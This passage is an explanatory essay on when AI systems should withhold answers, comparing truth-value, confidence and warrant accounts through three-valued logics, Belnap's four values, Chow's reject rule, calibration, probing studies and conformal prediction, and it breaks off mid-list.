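# When an AI system should withhold an answer: truth values, confidence or warrant

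## What does it mean for an AI system to leave a question open?

An AI system asked a yes-or-no question can answer yes, answer no, or do neither. Engineers have worked on the third option since at least 1970, mostly as a "reject option" for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. Philosophers have written about its human counterpart, suspended judgement, since antiquity. Chatbots have made the issue more pressing because people ask them all kinds of questions and get fluent replies whether or not good evidence supports them.

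Suppose a citizen asks a chatbot whether a minister took bribes. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) discusses a similar case involving a cabinet secretary and suspiciously cheap oil leases. The chatbot can assert the claim, putting it forward as true without a qualification that takes it back. It can also deny the claim by putting forward as true the negation, that the minister took no bribes. Denying a claim is more than declining to assert it. If the chatbot finds no record of payments, it has a reason not to say yes, but the missing record does not show that nobody paid. The chatbot's third option is to output *Undetermined*, which neither asserts nor denies the claim.

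An AI system that wrongly says a named person is guilty of something can do real damage to that person. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google over statements that its AI tools generated. Wrongly answering no may also protect someone who is guilty.

A question can be open for an AI system even though it has a definite answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tests language models with a puzzle in which someone has hidden a stamp in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it is not in the black one. The claim that the stamp is in the yellow case is either true or false, but the information given doesn't settle which. When the paper adds that the white case is empty too, it follows that the stamp is in the yellow one. A claim of bribery is likewise true or false even when the available information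 leaves it open.

### Abstention, refusal and other ways of not answering

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer for reasons to do with knowledge or evidence, and refuses when it withholds one for reasons of policy or harm, whether or not it knows the answer. For example, a chatbot abstains if it replies that its records do not settle the bribery question, but refuses if it withholds the answer because its operator forbids it to discuss allegations against politicians, even with a conviction on file. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, but found that the two are not independent, since suppressing abstention in a model also led it to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise decline.

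Usage of the term "abstention" varies. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as any refusal to answer and traces it to the question, the model's knowledge or human values. This broad definition suits a survey but is less useful for deciding when evidence is sufficient, because a refusal on grounds of harm doesn't show whether the evidence was sufficient.

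Hedged replies are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models physics questions about videos, is stricter and counts a model as having answered if it says it is "not entirely sure" but thinks the object goes left. Jülich would agree with the stricter rule, because a hedged reply can still work as a verdict. The citizen who hears that the minister "probably" took bribes concludes that the minister took them. The stricter rule seems right for accusations, at least, because "probably" weakens the charge without withdrawing it.

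Sometimes the problem is the question itself. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about indoor scenes, lists ambiguous references, false presuppositions and missing information among its five triggers for abstaining. But if two ministers share a surname, the chatbot should ask which one the citizen means, because until it knows, there is no definite claim to leave undetermined.

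Abstaining is separate from passing the case to a person, and either can happen without the other. A hospital can send a pathologist every tumour on which its software abstains, but a chatbot can abstain and leave a citizen with nobody to ask. A hospital may also want a pathologist to see cases that the software did answer.

An answer of "Unknown" doesn't prove that a system lacked evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) varied the answer options by adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions, turning "True", "False" and "Unknown" into lettered options, and replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate". It concluded that the prompt itself can produce abstentions.

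### Three accounts of when to withhold

On the truth-value account, a system should leave a question open when the claim is neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap. On the confidence account, it should do so when its confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer, falls below a chosen threshold. On the warrant account, it should do so when it lacks warrant, meaning grounds that meet a stated standard for asserting or denying the claim.

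The truth-value account draws on logics with more than two values. *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (2026) explains that in the logician Stephen Kleene's system, the third value represents the undefined or undetermined outcome of a computation that may not finish. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) gives a formula the truth value "undetermined" when the evidence supports neither it nor its negation. This is called a truth value but depends on the evidence, which is one reason people confuse the accounts.

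In Jülich's scheme, Undetermined means that the chatbot lacks entitlement, the standing that a warrant gives it to assert or deny something. It is "neither a truth-value gap nor a tunable reject option". To assert or deny anything, the chatbot must produce a certificate, a checkable record of the grounds for that particular answer. New public records can therefore move the bribery question from Undetermined to yes, but a higher score alone cannot. Engineers can enforce this kind of requirement with an evidence gate, which blocks an answer unless the system has found the required evidence.

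On whether Paris is the capital of France, nothing separates the accounts. They disagree in cases like these, with the threshold at 0.9 for illustration:

| Case | Truth value | Confidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister took bribes, but no evidence has come to light | Answer: the claim is true | Withhold, if neither yes nor no reaches 0.9 | Withhold: no grounds for either side |
| Of past holders of the office, 95% took bribes; the chatbot knows nothing else about this one | Answer: the claim is true or false | Assert, at 0.95 | Withhold: no ground concerns this minister |
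| "The minister is tall", of a borderline case | Withhold, if borderline claims have no truth value | Depends on the number the model produces | Withhold, unless a stated standard fixes a height |
| The minister took bribes and court records prove it, but the model's confidence is 0.6 | Answer: the claim is true | Withhold | Assert, citing the records |

The truth-value column is obviously odd, because a chatbot can learn from it that the question has an answer without learning what the answer is. The confidence column is odd in a less obvious way. If only 2% of ministers take bribes, a chatbot with no other evidence has a confidence of 0.98 in "no", so in the top row it will deny a true claim.

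Philosophers usually approach the base-rate problem through lotteries. McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* gives the standard version, in which you hold one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery and know nothing else relevant. Should you believe that your ticket will lose, believe that it won't, or suspend judgement? If only one ticket wins, the probability that yours will lose is 0.9999, which is above almost any threshold. The confidence and warrant accounts disagree about whether that is enough to say flatly "this ticket will lose".

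### What a confidence score tells

A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the system is right, and that match is called calibration. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. If it answers everything, it gets 140 of 200 right, or 70%. With a threshold of 0.7, it gives only the answers at 0.8, and 80% of those are right. But its coverage, the share of questions it answers, drops to 50%, and it withholds 60 correct answers.

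Calibration describes groups of answers, so a system can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores provide almost no information about an individual case. Suppose 30 in every 100 accused ministers turn out to be guilty. A chatbot that gives every accusation a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a guilty minister from an innocent one. Wen and colleagues also note that most methods for making language models abstain compare estimated confidence with a threshold, but that whether a question is answerable at all is hard to capture with a confidence score for an answer.

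The philosopher del Rio rejects the view that an open question is one with a confidence of 0.5, with the example of another large lottery that has one more winning ticket than losing tickets. Your confidence of winning should be slightly above 0.5, yet suspending judgement still looks like the sensible response. A band around 0.5 would include this case. But if suspending judgement is also right in the 10,000-ticket lottery, the band would have to cover nearly the whole scale to include that too.

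### How a classifier comes to abstain

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, sorts abstaining classifiers by why they abstain on a given input and, independently, by how their builders gave them the option. Her main example is a classifier that labels a tumour malignant or benign from two measurements, the smallest nucleus perimeter and the proportion of concave points. Each tumour in the training data is a point on a graph, with a known diagnosis. Training fits a line that separates malignant from benign points with as few errors as possible, and a new tumour gets the label for the side it falls on.

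In ambiguity abstention, the system withholds a diagnosis because the new tumour lies where malignant and benign points overlap, so either label is plausible. In outlier abstention, it does so because the tumour lies far from all the training data. Outliers can be detected from the measurements alone, but detecting ambiguous cases also requires the diagnoses, and often the trained model. A confidence threshold may catch the ambiguous tumour and miss the outlier, because a classifier that bases its confidence on distance from the line separating the two classes can give a high score to a point far from that line.

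Outliers arise in different ways. When a dog-breed classifier is shown a cat, none of its labels is right. If it was trained only on summer pictures and is shown a husky in snow, one of its labels is right, but it has had no chance to learn what such a picture looks like. More varied training pictures would solve the second problem.

*Attached* abstention adds a separate component to a classifier. The component can screen inputs before the classifier runs, which suits outliers, or suppress the classifier's label if its certainty is below a threshold. In *merged* abstention, the system learns to abstain while it learns to classify. A simple method is to include training examples that people have marked "abstention", such as blurred photographs. This is slow, and people are bad at predicting which cases will be hard for a machine. The other method keeps the ordinary labels but changes the training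 penalties, so that the system is penalized for abstaining, but less than for a mistake.

Schuster excludes chatbots from her discussion, but her distinction between attached and merged abstention applies to them fairly well. A filter that hides low-confidence answers is attached abstention. Wen and colleagues report that some developers replace a language model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and train the model further on the result. This resembles merged abstention with marked examples, except that the marks come from the model's own failures, so developers don't have to foresee them.

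The choice affects how an abstention can be explained to the user. When an attached component suppresses a label, the direct explanation is only that certainty was too low. A merged system can connect abstention to features of the input. Schuster describes an experiment in which Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images, smudged those images, and marked none of them "abstention". The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map of the areas that drove its output highlighted the smudge. When they instead scrambled the labels of all the monkey pictures, the map highlighted the monkeys' features.

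### Suspended judgement

Schuster also asks whether any of this is what people do when they suspend judgement. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, treat suspension as a third option beside belief and disbelief. Friedman, in *Suspended judgment*, argues that it is, or at least involves, an attitude, not just the absence of the other two. Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), in *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, locate it in the reply "can't say" to a yes-or-no question. Someone who sincerely gives that reply has considered the question and refrains from both answers. Cavemen were not agnostic about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, because they had never considered the question. Similarly, a chatbot that fails to answer the bribery question because its server crashed has not left the question open.

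Friedman has since made the stronger claim, in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), that suspension is like curiosity. Both are directed at a question and bring a pull towards answering it. McGrath objects that someone can suspend judgement and also shelve the inquiry, perhaps because the evidence is very messy and better evidence may arrive next year. Friedman answers that the pull need not lead to any activity, since someone can stay curious about something for years and never look it up. If she is right, a tumour classifier that abstains does not suspend judgement in the full sense, because it has no interest in the answer.

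Ferrari and Incurvati ask for less, and their distinctions bear more directly on the three accounts. Nobody will ever learn whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but most people suppose that there is a fact of the matter. Ferrari and Incurvati call this stance epistemic agnosticism and distinguish it from indeterminacy agnosticism, which holds that there is no such fact. Philosophers disagree about which stance fits a borderline case like "Alice is tall". Timothy Williamson thinks that she is tall or she isn't and we cannot know which, while supervaluationists think that the claim is neither true nor false. Both sides answer "can't say", but only the supervaluationists give the reason that the truth-value account requires.

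People also suspend judgement for different kinds of reasons. Zinke (2021), in *Rational suspension*, separates *privative* suspension, for lack of sufficient evidence either way, from *positive* suspension, where some evidence is itself a reason to suspend. Schuster matches ambiguity abstention to the privative kind, because the evidence for the two labels conflicts, and outlier abstention to the positive kind, because being an outlier is a reason to abstain. The match is imperfect, since one of her own examples of a positive reason is a cup on the border between blue and green, which in a colour classifier would fall where the classes overlap. Freitag and Zinke (2026), in *Suspension and Scepticism*, tentatively suggest that the privative kind, simply refraining from belief and disbelief, matters most for epistemology.

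Schuster concludes that only merged systems can suspend judgment. In an attached system, such as a classifier with an added threshold, the classifier has already chosen "malignant" before the added component checks whether that choice is certain enough. She also doubts that merged systems suspend judgment if they learn from labelled examples, because "abstention" is then one more label to get right.

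That is a fair point about belief, but Undetermined concerns what a system puts forward, so the point does not disqualify attached systems from returning it. A journalist who is privately sure that a minister took bribes may still decline to print it because she lacks documents. Ferrari and Incurvati note that a person can answer "can't say" while believing the claim. On the warrant account, a chatbot should also be able to withhold a yes that it has already computed.

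## Can truth values tell a system when to withhold?

On the truth-value account, Undetermined describes the claim itself, not the system or its evidence. Some logicians give such a claim a third truth value, beside true and false, while others say it has no truth value. Whether either view gives a good rule for withholding depends partly on how the third value behaves in longer sentences, and partly on whether the claims systems leave open really lack a truth value.

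### Logics with a third value

Stephen Kleene published his "strong" truth tables in 1938. They use T for true, F for false and U for a third value. "Not" swaps T and F and leaves U unchanged. With the other connectives, a sentence that contains a U part gets the value T or F if it would have that same value whether the U were T or F. Otherwise the sentence is U. For example, "the minister took bribes and Paris is in Spain" is false even if its first half is U, because an "and" sentence is false whenever one half is false.

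| p | q | p and q | p or q | if p then q (Kleene) | if p then q (Łukasiewicz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | T | U | U |
| T | F | F | T | F | F |
| U | T | U | T | T | T |
| U | U | U | U | U | **T** |
| U | F | F | U | U | U |
| F | T | F | T | T | T |
| F | U | F | U | T | T |
| F | F | F | F | T | T |

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had already published a three-valued logic in 1920. It differs from Kleene's only in the value of "if p then q" when p and q are both U. Łukasiewicz wrote the values as 0, ½ and 1, with ½ corresponding to U, and gave "if p then q" the value min(1, 1 − p + q), which is 1 when p and q are both ½. So when "the minister took bribes" is U, "if the minister took bribes, then the minister took bribes" is true in Łukasiewicz's logic but U in Kleene's.

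Both logics have trouble with "p or not p" when p is U, because "not p" is then U as well and the table gives U for the whole. A chatbot that followed either logic would leave open the claim that the minister either took bribes or didn't. It would also leave open the contradiction that the minister both took bribes and didn't. The tables determine the value of the whole only from the values of its two halves, regardless of whether one half is the negation of the other.

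Supervaluationism, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1960s and Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975, takes that fact into account. Suppose the minister is 180 cm tall, and ordinary usage allows us to draw the line for "tall" anywhere between 175 and 185 cm. Some of these lines make the minister tall and others don't, so "the minister is tall" is neither true nor false. But "the minister is tall or not tall" holds wherever we draw the line, so supervaluationists count it as true. The drawback is that an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is. Truth tables also stop working, because when p is U, "p or p" and "p or not p" both combine two U sentences, yet the first is U and the second is true.

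"p or not p" also holds in probability theory. If a system's confidence in p is c, its confidence in "not p" is 1 − c, so its confidence in "p or not p" is c + (1 − c) = 1.

The problem also comes up in ordinary questions. In the puzzle of the hidden stamp, once we know that the black case is empty, "it is in the yellow case" and "it is in the white case" are both still open. If we mark both U, Kleene's table gives U for "it is in the yellow or the white case", although we know that this is true. A system can avoid the mistake with the supervaluationists' method, listing every arrangement that the information allows and saying yes to whatever holds in all of them. Here the arrangements are places where the stamp might be, rather than ways of drawing a line, and the stamp is definitely in one of them. The system is working out what its evidence entails, so it can use the method without assuming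 truth-value gaps.

### Claims that may lack a truth value

Vague claims are the usual candidates for truth-value gaps, though Williamson denies that even these have gaps. Claims with a false presupposition are also candidates. P. F. Strawson held that "the present king of France is bald" is neither true nor false, since France has no king, whereas Bertrand Russell called it false because he took it to assert, among other things, that there is a king. "The minister has stopped taking bribes" raises the same problem if the minister never took any. Łukasiewicz had future events in mind. He thought nothing yet made it true or false that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. Many philosophers reply that such a claim is already true or false and we just can't tell which.

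Claims about groups make a cleaner test, because an experimenter can state all the facts. If three of five patients improved after taking a drug, "the patients improved" is not true, but neither is "the patients didn't improve". Linguists call this the homogeneity gap. "All the patients improved" has no such gap and is false. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 such scenarios for *Neither True nor False* and asked seven open models to label sentences about them "true", "false" or "neither". They didn't offer "unknown", because each scenario gave every relevant fact.

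With a plain instruction, the models labelled both the positive sentence and its negation "neither" in 5% of scenarios on average, and no model did so in more than 15%. The models called the negated sentence false in 84% of cases. They made almost no mistakes about "all" and "not all", so they had understood the scenarios. When Nakshbandi and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, the models tended to read "the dogs barked" as "all the dogs barked" and then call it false. Explaining the rule in the prompt raised the share of scenarios in which Yi-1.5 labelled both sentences "neither" from 1% to 56%, but it made Llama-3.1 call both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. All seven models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so much stronger models may well do better.

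But if a doctor asks a chatbot whether the patients improved, it should say that three did and two didn't. "Undetermined" would be a poor answer, since the doctor would probably take it to mean that the results were missing or inconclusive. The chatbot can also give the minister's height in centimetres, or point out that there were no bribes to stop taking. To call any of these claims "neither true nor false", it would need to know the facts that create the gap, and it can usually just report them. These gaps seem to call for a fuller answer or a correction more than for withholding. Future events are different, if they involve gaps at all, because there is no fact yet to report.

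### Claims that are true or false without evidence

The bribery claim is either true or false, and the chatbot withholds an answer only because it lacks evidence. Suppose one chatbot can search a court archive containing proof of the payments and another can't. The first should say yes and the second should return Undetermined. If Undetermined were a truth value, the same claim would be both true and not true. If the court then opened its archive to the second chatbot, that chatbot's answer should change, although nothing about the payments would have changed.

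A defender of the account could reply that truth consists in what the available evidence establishes. The third output would then be hard to distinguish from denial. In ordinary speech, "it is not true that the minister took bribes" means that the minister took none. If missing evidence made the claim not true, the chatbot would therefore also be entitled to answer "no". The defender can avoid this by distinguishing "not true" from "not", as many believers in truth-value gaps do for vague claims. That distinction is defensible in logic, but a citizen reading the chatbot's reply is unlikely to draw it.

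L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism in mathematics, held that a statement has no truth value until someone proves or refutes it, but even he did not add a third value. Jülich explains that Brouwer distinguished statements that are proved, statements that are refuted, undecided statements with a known method for deciding them, and undecided statements without one.

### Belnap's computer

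In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions from what people have told it. Since those people may disagree, it can't safely use classical logic, in which everything follows from a contradiction. If one person told it that a minister took bribes and another told it that he didn't, classical logic would let it deduce that Paris is in Spain. Belnap's logic avoids this by recording separately whether anyone has told the computer that a claim is true and whether anyone has told it that the claim is false.

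| Value | Told true? | Told false? | Reports about the bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | One newspaper reports them |
| False | No | Yes | One newspaper reports that there were none |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Two newspapers disagree |
| None | No | No | No newspaper has covered the matter |

A database that treats missing facts as false would answer "no" in the last row, where Belnap's computer answers "None".

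Negating a sentence swaps its two records. "A and B" is told true if both parts are told true, and told false if at least one part is told false. "A or B" is told true if at least one part is told true, and told false only if both parts are told false. If no claim has the value Both, these rules give exactly Kleene's tables, with None in place of U.

Combining Both with None gives odd results. Suppose two newspapers disagree about whether the minister took bribes (Both) and nobody has reported on whether an aide knew (None). "The minister took bribes and the aide knew" is then False, because one newspaper denies the first half and nothing supports the second. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which uses Belnap's logic and checks its algebra by computer, describes this as resolving the two kinds of ambiguity pessimistically. "Or" resolves them optimistically, so "The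 minister took bribes or the aide knew" is True even though its only support is one newspaper that another contradicts.

These are truth values in the algebraic sense, since a logician can use the term for whatever the tables combine. Some philosophers, such as Graham Priest, also believe that a few sentences are both true and false, for example "this sentence is false". But two newspapers can't make it both true and false that a minister took bribes by disagreeing about it. *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) explains None as a lack of any information and Both as the inconsistency of claiming true and false together. It also credits Belnap with noticing that the values have two orders. The logical order runs from False at the bottom to True at the top, with None and Both between them. The information order has None at the bottom, True and False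 in the middle, and Both at the top. Each new report either leaves a claim where it is in the information order or moves it up. That makes sense for a record of what people have said, but not for whether the minister took bribes, which new reports can't change.

Belnap's values are therefore better understood as evidence reports. They help a system decide whether to withhold, because None and Both are different reasons for returning Undetermined. If the value is None, the citizen needs to find a source, and if it is Both, the citizen needs to find out which source is wrong. But True and False don't automatically justify an answer. A chatbot that asserted everything marked True would assert the "or" sentence about the minister and the aide, even though only a disputed report supports it.

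Allen (2025) applies the idea to language models in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, which describes a "Belnap computer" whose informant is a language model. A reasoning program sends the model a simple claim, and the model reports separately whether it could verify the claim and whether it could refute it. The program then reasons from these reports in a logic that tolerates contradictions. Allen shows that using a language model in this role preserves the soundness and completeness of the reasoning method. This doesn't guarantee that the model's reports are accurate, so if the model wrongly reports that it has verified the bribery claim, the program can still reach a false conclusion through valid reasoning.

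*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) prompts a model for separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity instead of yes-or-no reports. A single confidence score of 0.5 in the bribery claim could reflect two conflicting reports or no reports, and separate scores can distinguish these cases. The paper presents its scores as a richer input for calibration and abstention rules, not as a replacement for them. A developer still has to decide how high the truth score must be before the system says yes.

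### What does a probe for "neither" detect?

A model might also have an internal signal for claims that it should leave open, whatever it says when asked. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for one in 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They write K for what a model has learned in training and P(φ | K) for the support that K gives a statement φ, and they set two thresholds, ζ and ξ:

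- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ.

"Neither" therefore means insufficient support, not a truth-value gap. If both thresholds are 0.9 and the numbers are ordinary probabilities, "neither" covers every statement with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which is the confidence account restated in terms of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that support for a statement and support for its negation must add up to 1. But without that assumption, a model could assign strong support to both, and their definitions would make the statement true and false at once. Their three labels don't include Belnap's fourth value, which covers that case.

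The researchers invented names so that they could write statements no model could have learned anything about. A program learned which letter sequences are common in real names and used them to generate new names. The researchers discarded any that appeared in reference databases or word lists, and for most types of name they also searched the web. They mixed statements about the invented names with true and false statements about real ones, and put a "not" in about half the statements of each kind.

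| Dataset | Statements | With invented names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 7,252 | 1,752 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
| Medical indications | 6,903 | 1,000 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
| Word definitions | 8,500 | 3,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Earlier probes usually read only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a statement. This one considers every token, because nobody knows in advance which ones will carry the signal. Its first stage learns which tokens best separate one kind of statement from the others. The second keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "the city of Riga is in Latvia", and the third trains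 an ordinary linear classifier on them. They did this separately for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined the three results. Finally, conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled statements to find which labels are plausible for a new statement, so that the right label is among them at least 90% of the time on average. If no label or more than one is plausible, the probe abstains.

The probe's score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The probe averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words, counting every test statement, including those on which it would abstain. Asking the models directly worked much less well. The best scores were 0.82 on cities, 0.52 on medicines and 0.35 on words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, labeled 94% of the statements about invented words false.

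The probe detects something that the models' answers don't show. Across the models and datasets, it labelled 94% to 100% of the statements with invented names "neither", but at most 4% of the statements about real things. The second figure is suspiciously low, because small models surely lack sufficient support for many true statements about real medicines, and the paper's definition makes those statements "neither" too. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, the probe abstained on 35% of the true medical statements and labelled only 1% "neither". It seems to distinguish uncertainty about a real medicine from "neither".

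This happens because every "neither" example in the training data contained invented names, and every real statement had the label "true" or "false", whether or not the model knew the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize earlier work on probes for using facts about the world to judge what a model knows, since a model may have no knowledge of, for example, the city of Bissau. But their own labels have the same weakness. A probe could do well on this task by detecting unfamiliar names, without measuring support for the claim.

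Two further results don't rule this out. A probe trained on word definitions also worked on cities, with an average score of 0.90. But a detector of unfamiliar names would also transfer, since all three datasets use invented names. The researchers also changed the models' activations along the direction the probe associates with "true". In 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the effect on the probability of the correct words differed significantly from the effect on random words. That is good evidence that the models use the "true" signal, but the researchers didn't run the same test for "neither".

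Invented names also bring back the problem of failed presuppositions. Since there is no Staakess, Strawson would probably say that the statement about it is neither true nor false, and Russell that it is false. The experiment can't separate the effects of a missing truth value, missing support and an unfamiliar name, because its "neither" statements have all three. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts from after a model's training. Such a fact about a familiar person would be a particularly useful test, because it would resemble the bribery case, where the model has probably seen the minister's name thousands of times and lacks only the evidence about the bribes.

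## How does a confidence threshold decide when to withhold?

On the confidence account, the right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Chow worked out the best rule for when pattern-recognition systems should withhold an answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and engineers still use it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *a* for abstaining. Let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer is right.

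1. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
2. If it abstains, the cost is a, whatever the truth is.
3. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when a < 1 − p, which is the same as p < 1 − a.

If a is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. When a chatbot's confidence that the minister took bribes is 0.7, saying yes has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for abstaining, so it should abstain. At 0.9 the expected loss is 0.1, so it should say yes. The probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes", so the chatbot should say yes above 0.8, say no below 0.2 and return Undetermined in between. If a is 0.5 or more, it should never abstain, because the likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

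Tests of language models usually award points instead, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above 0 when p > L/(1 + L). The threshold is therefore 0.8 when L = 4, just as it is when a = 0.2. These are the same rule because the costs 0, 0.2 and 1 can be written as scores of 0, −0.2 and −1. Adding 0.2 to each score gives 0.2, 0 and −0.8, and dividing by 0.2 gives 1, 0 and −4. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score.

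| Threshold | Cost of abstaining, if an error costs 1 | Error penalty, if a right answer earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

The two errors may not be equally bad. Suppose the penalty is 10 for wrongly saying that the minister took bribes, 1 for wrongly saying that he didn't, and still 0.2 for abstaining. Saying yes is better than abstaining only if 10(1 − p) < 0.2, so the threshold for "yes" rises to 0.98, while the threshold for "no" stays at 0.8. The penalty for abstaining can vary too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, so a developer could make it higher for an emergency than for a trivia question.

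Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can work better. For example, if a tumour classifier exaggerates the probability of "malignant" but not of "benign", a higher threshold for "malignant" can correct for that. But many errors don't change the decision. With a threshold of 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

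### Trading coverage for accuracy

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how much coverage a higher threshold costs on 500 factual questions with 12 versions of small open language models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The averages were:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Right answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 47% | 47% |
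| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | about 33% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | about 14% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | about 4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the models withheld more than 90% of the answers they would have got right. If their confidence scores had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they would have answered 47% of the questions, all correctly. The number of right answers that a high threshold withholds therefore depends heavily on how good the confidence scores are.

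Engineers call the choice of a point on this curve selective classification. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three ways to choose the point. A hospital could set a penalty for abstaining and apply Chow's rule. It could set the highest error rate it will accept and have the classifier label as many tumours as possible within that limit. If its pathologists have time to review only a fifth of the tumours, it could fix coverage at 80% and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to choose the most probable label and abstain when its probability is too low. The hospital can therefore choose a threshold without first agreeing on the penalty for an error.

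### Where the confidence score comes from

A tumour classifier usually produces a probability for each label. With a chatbot, developers have several signals to choose from.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token at each step of generating text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which takes almost no computation. But the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Lisbon" and "It was Lisbon". Companies also often restrict access to these probabilities, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A variant called P(True) avoids the wording problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct and reading off the probability of "true". In Moon's test,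 P(True) ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 66% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%.

*Stated confidence* is the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. Any chatbot can be asked for one, but the percentages tend to be too high. In eight of Moon's 12 model versions, at least 93% of the answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more, although no version got more than 61% of the questions right. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

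*Agreement between samples* is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If a chatbot answers the bribery question ten times and says yes nine times, "yes" scores 0.9. Ten attempts take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

*Semantic entropy* groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect invented answers. Its simplest form is −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. If nine of ten answers name Lisbon, however they are worded, and one names Porto, the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five cities, it is 1.61. Yes-or-no questions have only two groups of answers, so semantic entropy ranks them in the same order as simple agreement does.

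None of these signals is calibrated automatically. A developer can correct for this by collecting questions with known answers, checking how often answers with a raw score of, say, 0.9 are right, and replacing 0.9 with the observed share. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to raw P(True), the models scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. After recalibration, they scored slightly better than if they had always abstained. But the correction may not carry over to new kinds of questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the same threshold to another set, the models again scored worse than if they had always abstained.

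Developers can also train a model to state more useful confidence scores. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model's scores across many questions, finds the threshold that meets a chosen error limit, and rewards scores that fall on the correct side of it. A second reward encourages finer distinctions between scores, because models otherwise tend to repeat a few round numbers.

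### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used to make their probe abstain, sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For a yes-or-no question and an error limit of 10%, it works like this:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the system didn't see in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. A high score means that the system did badly.
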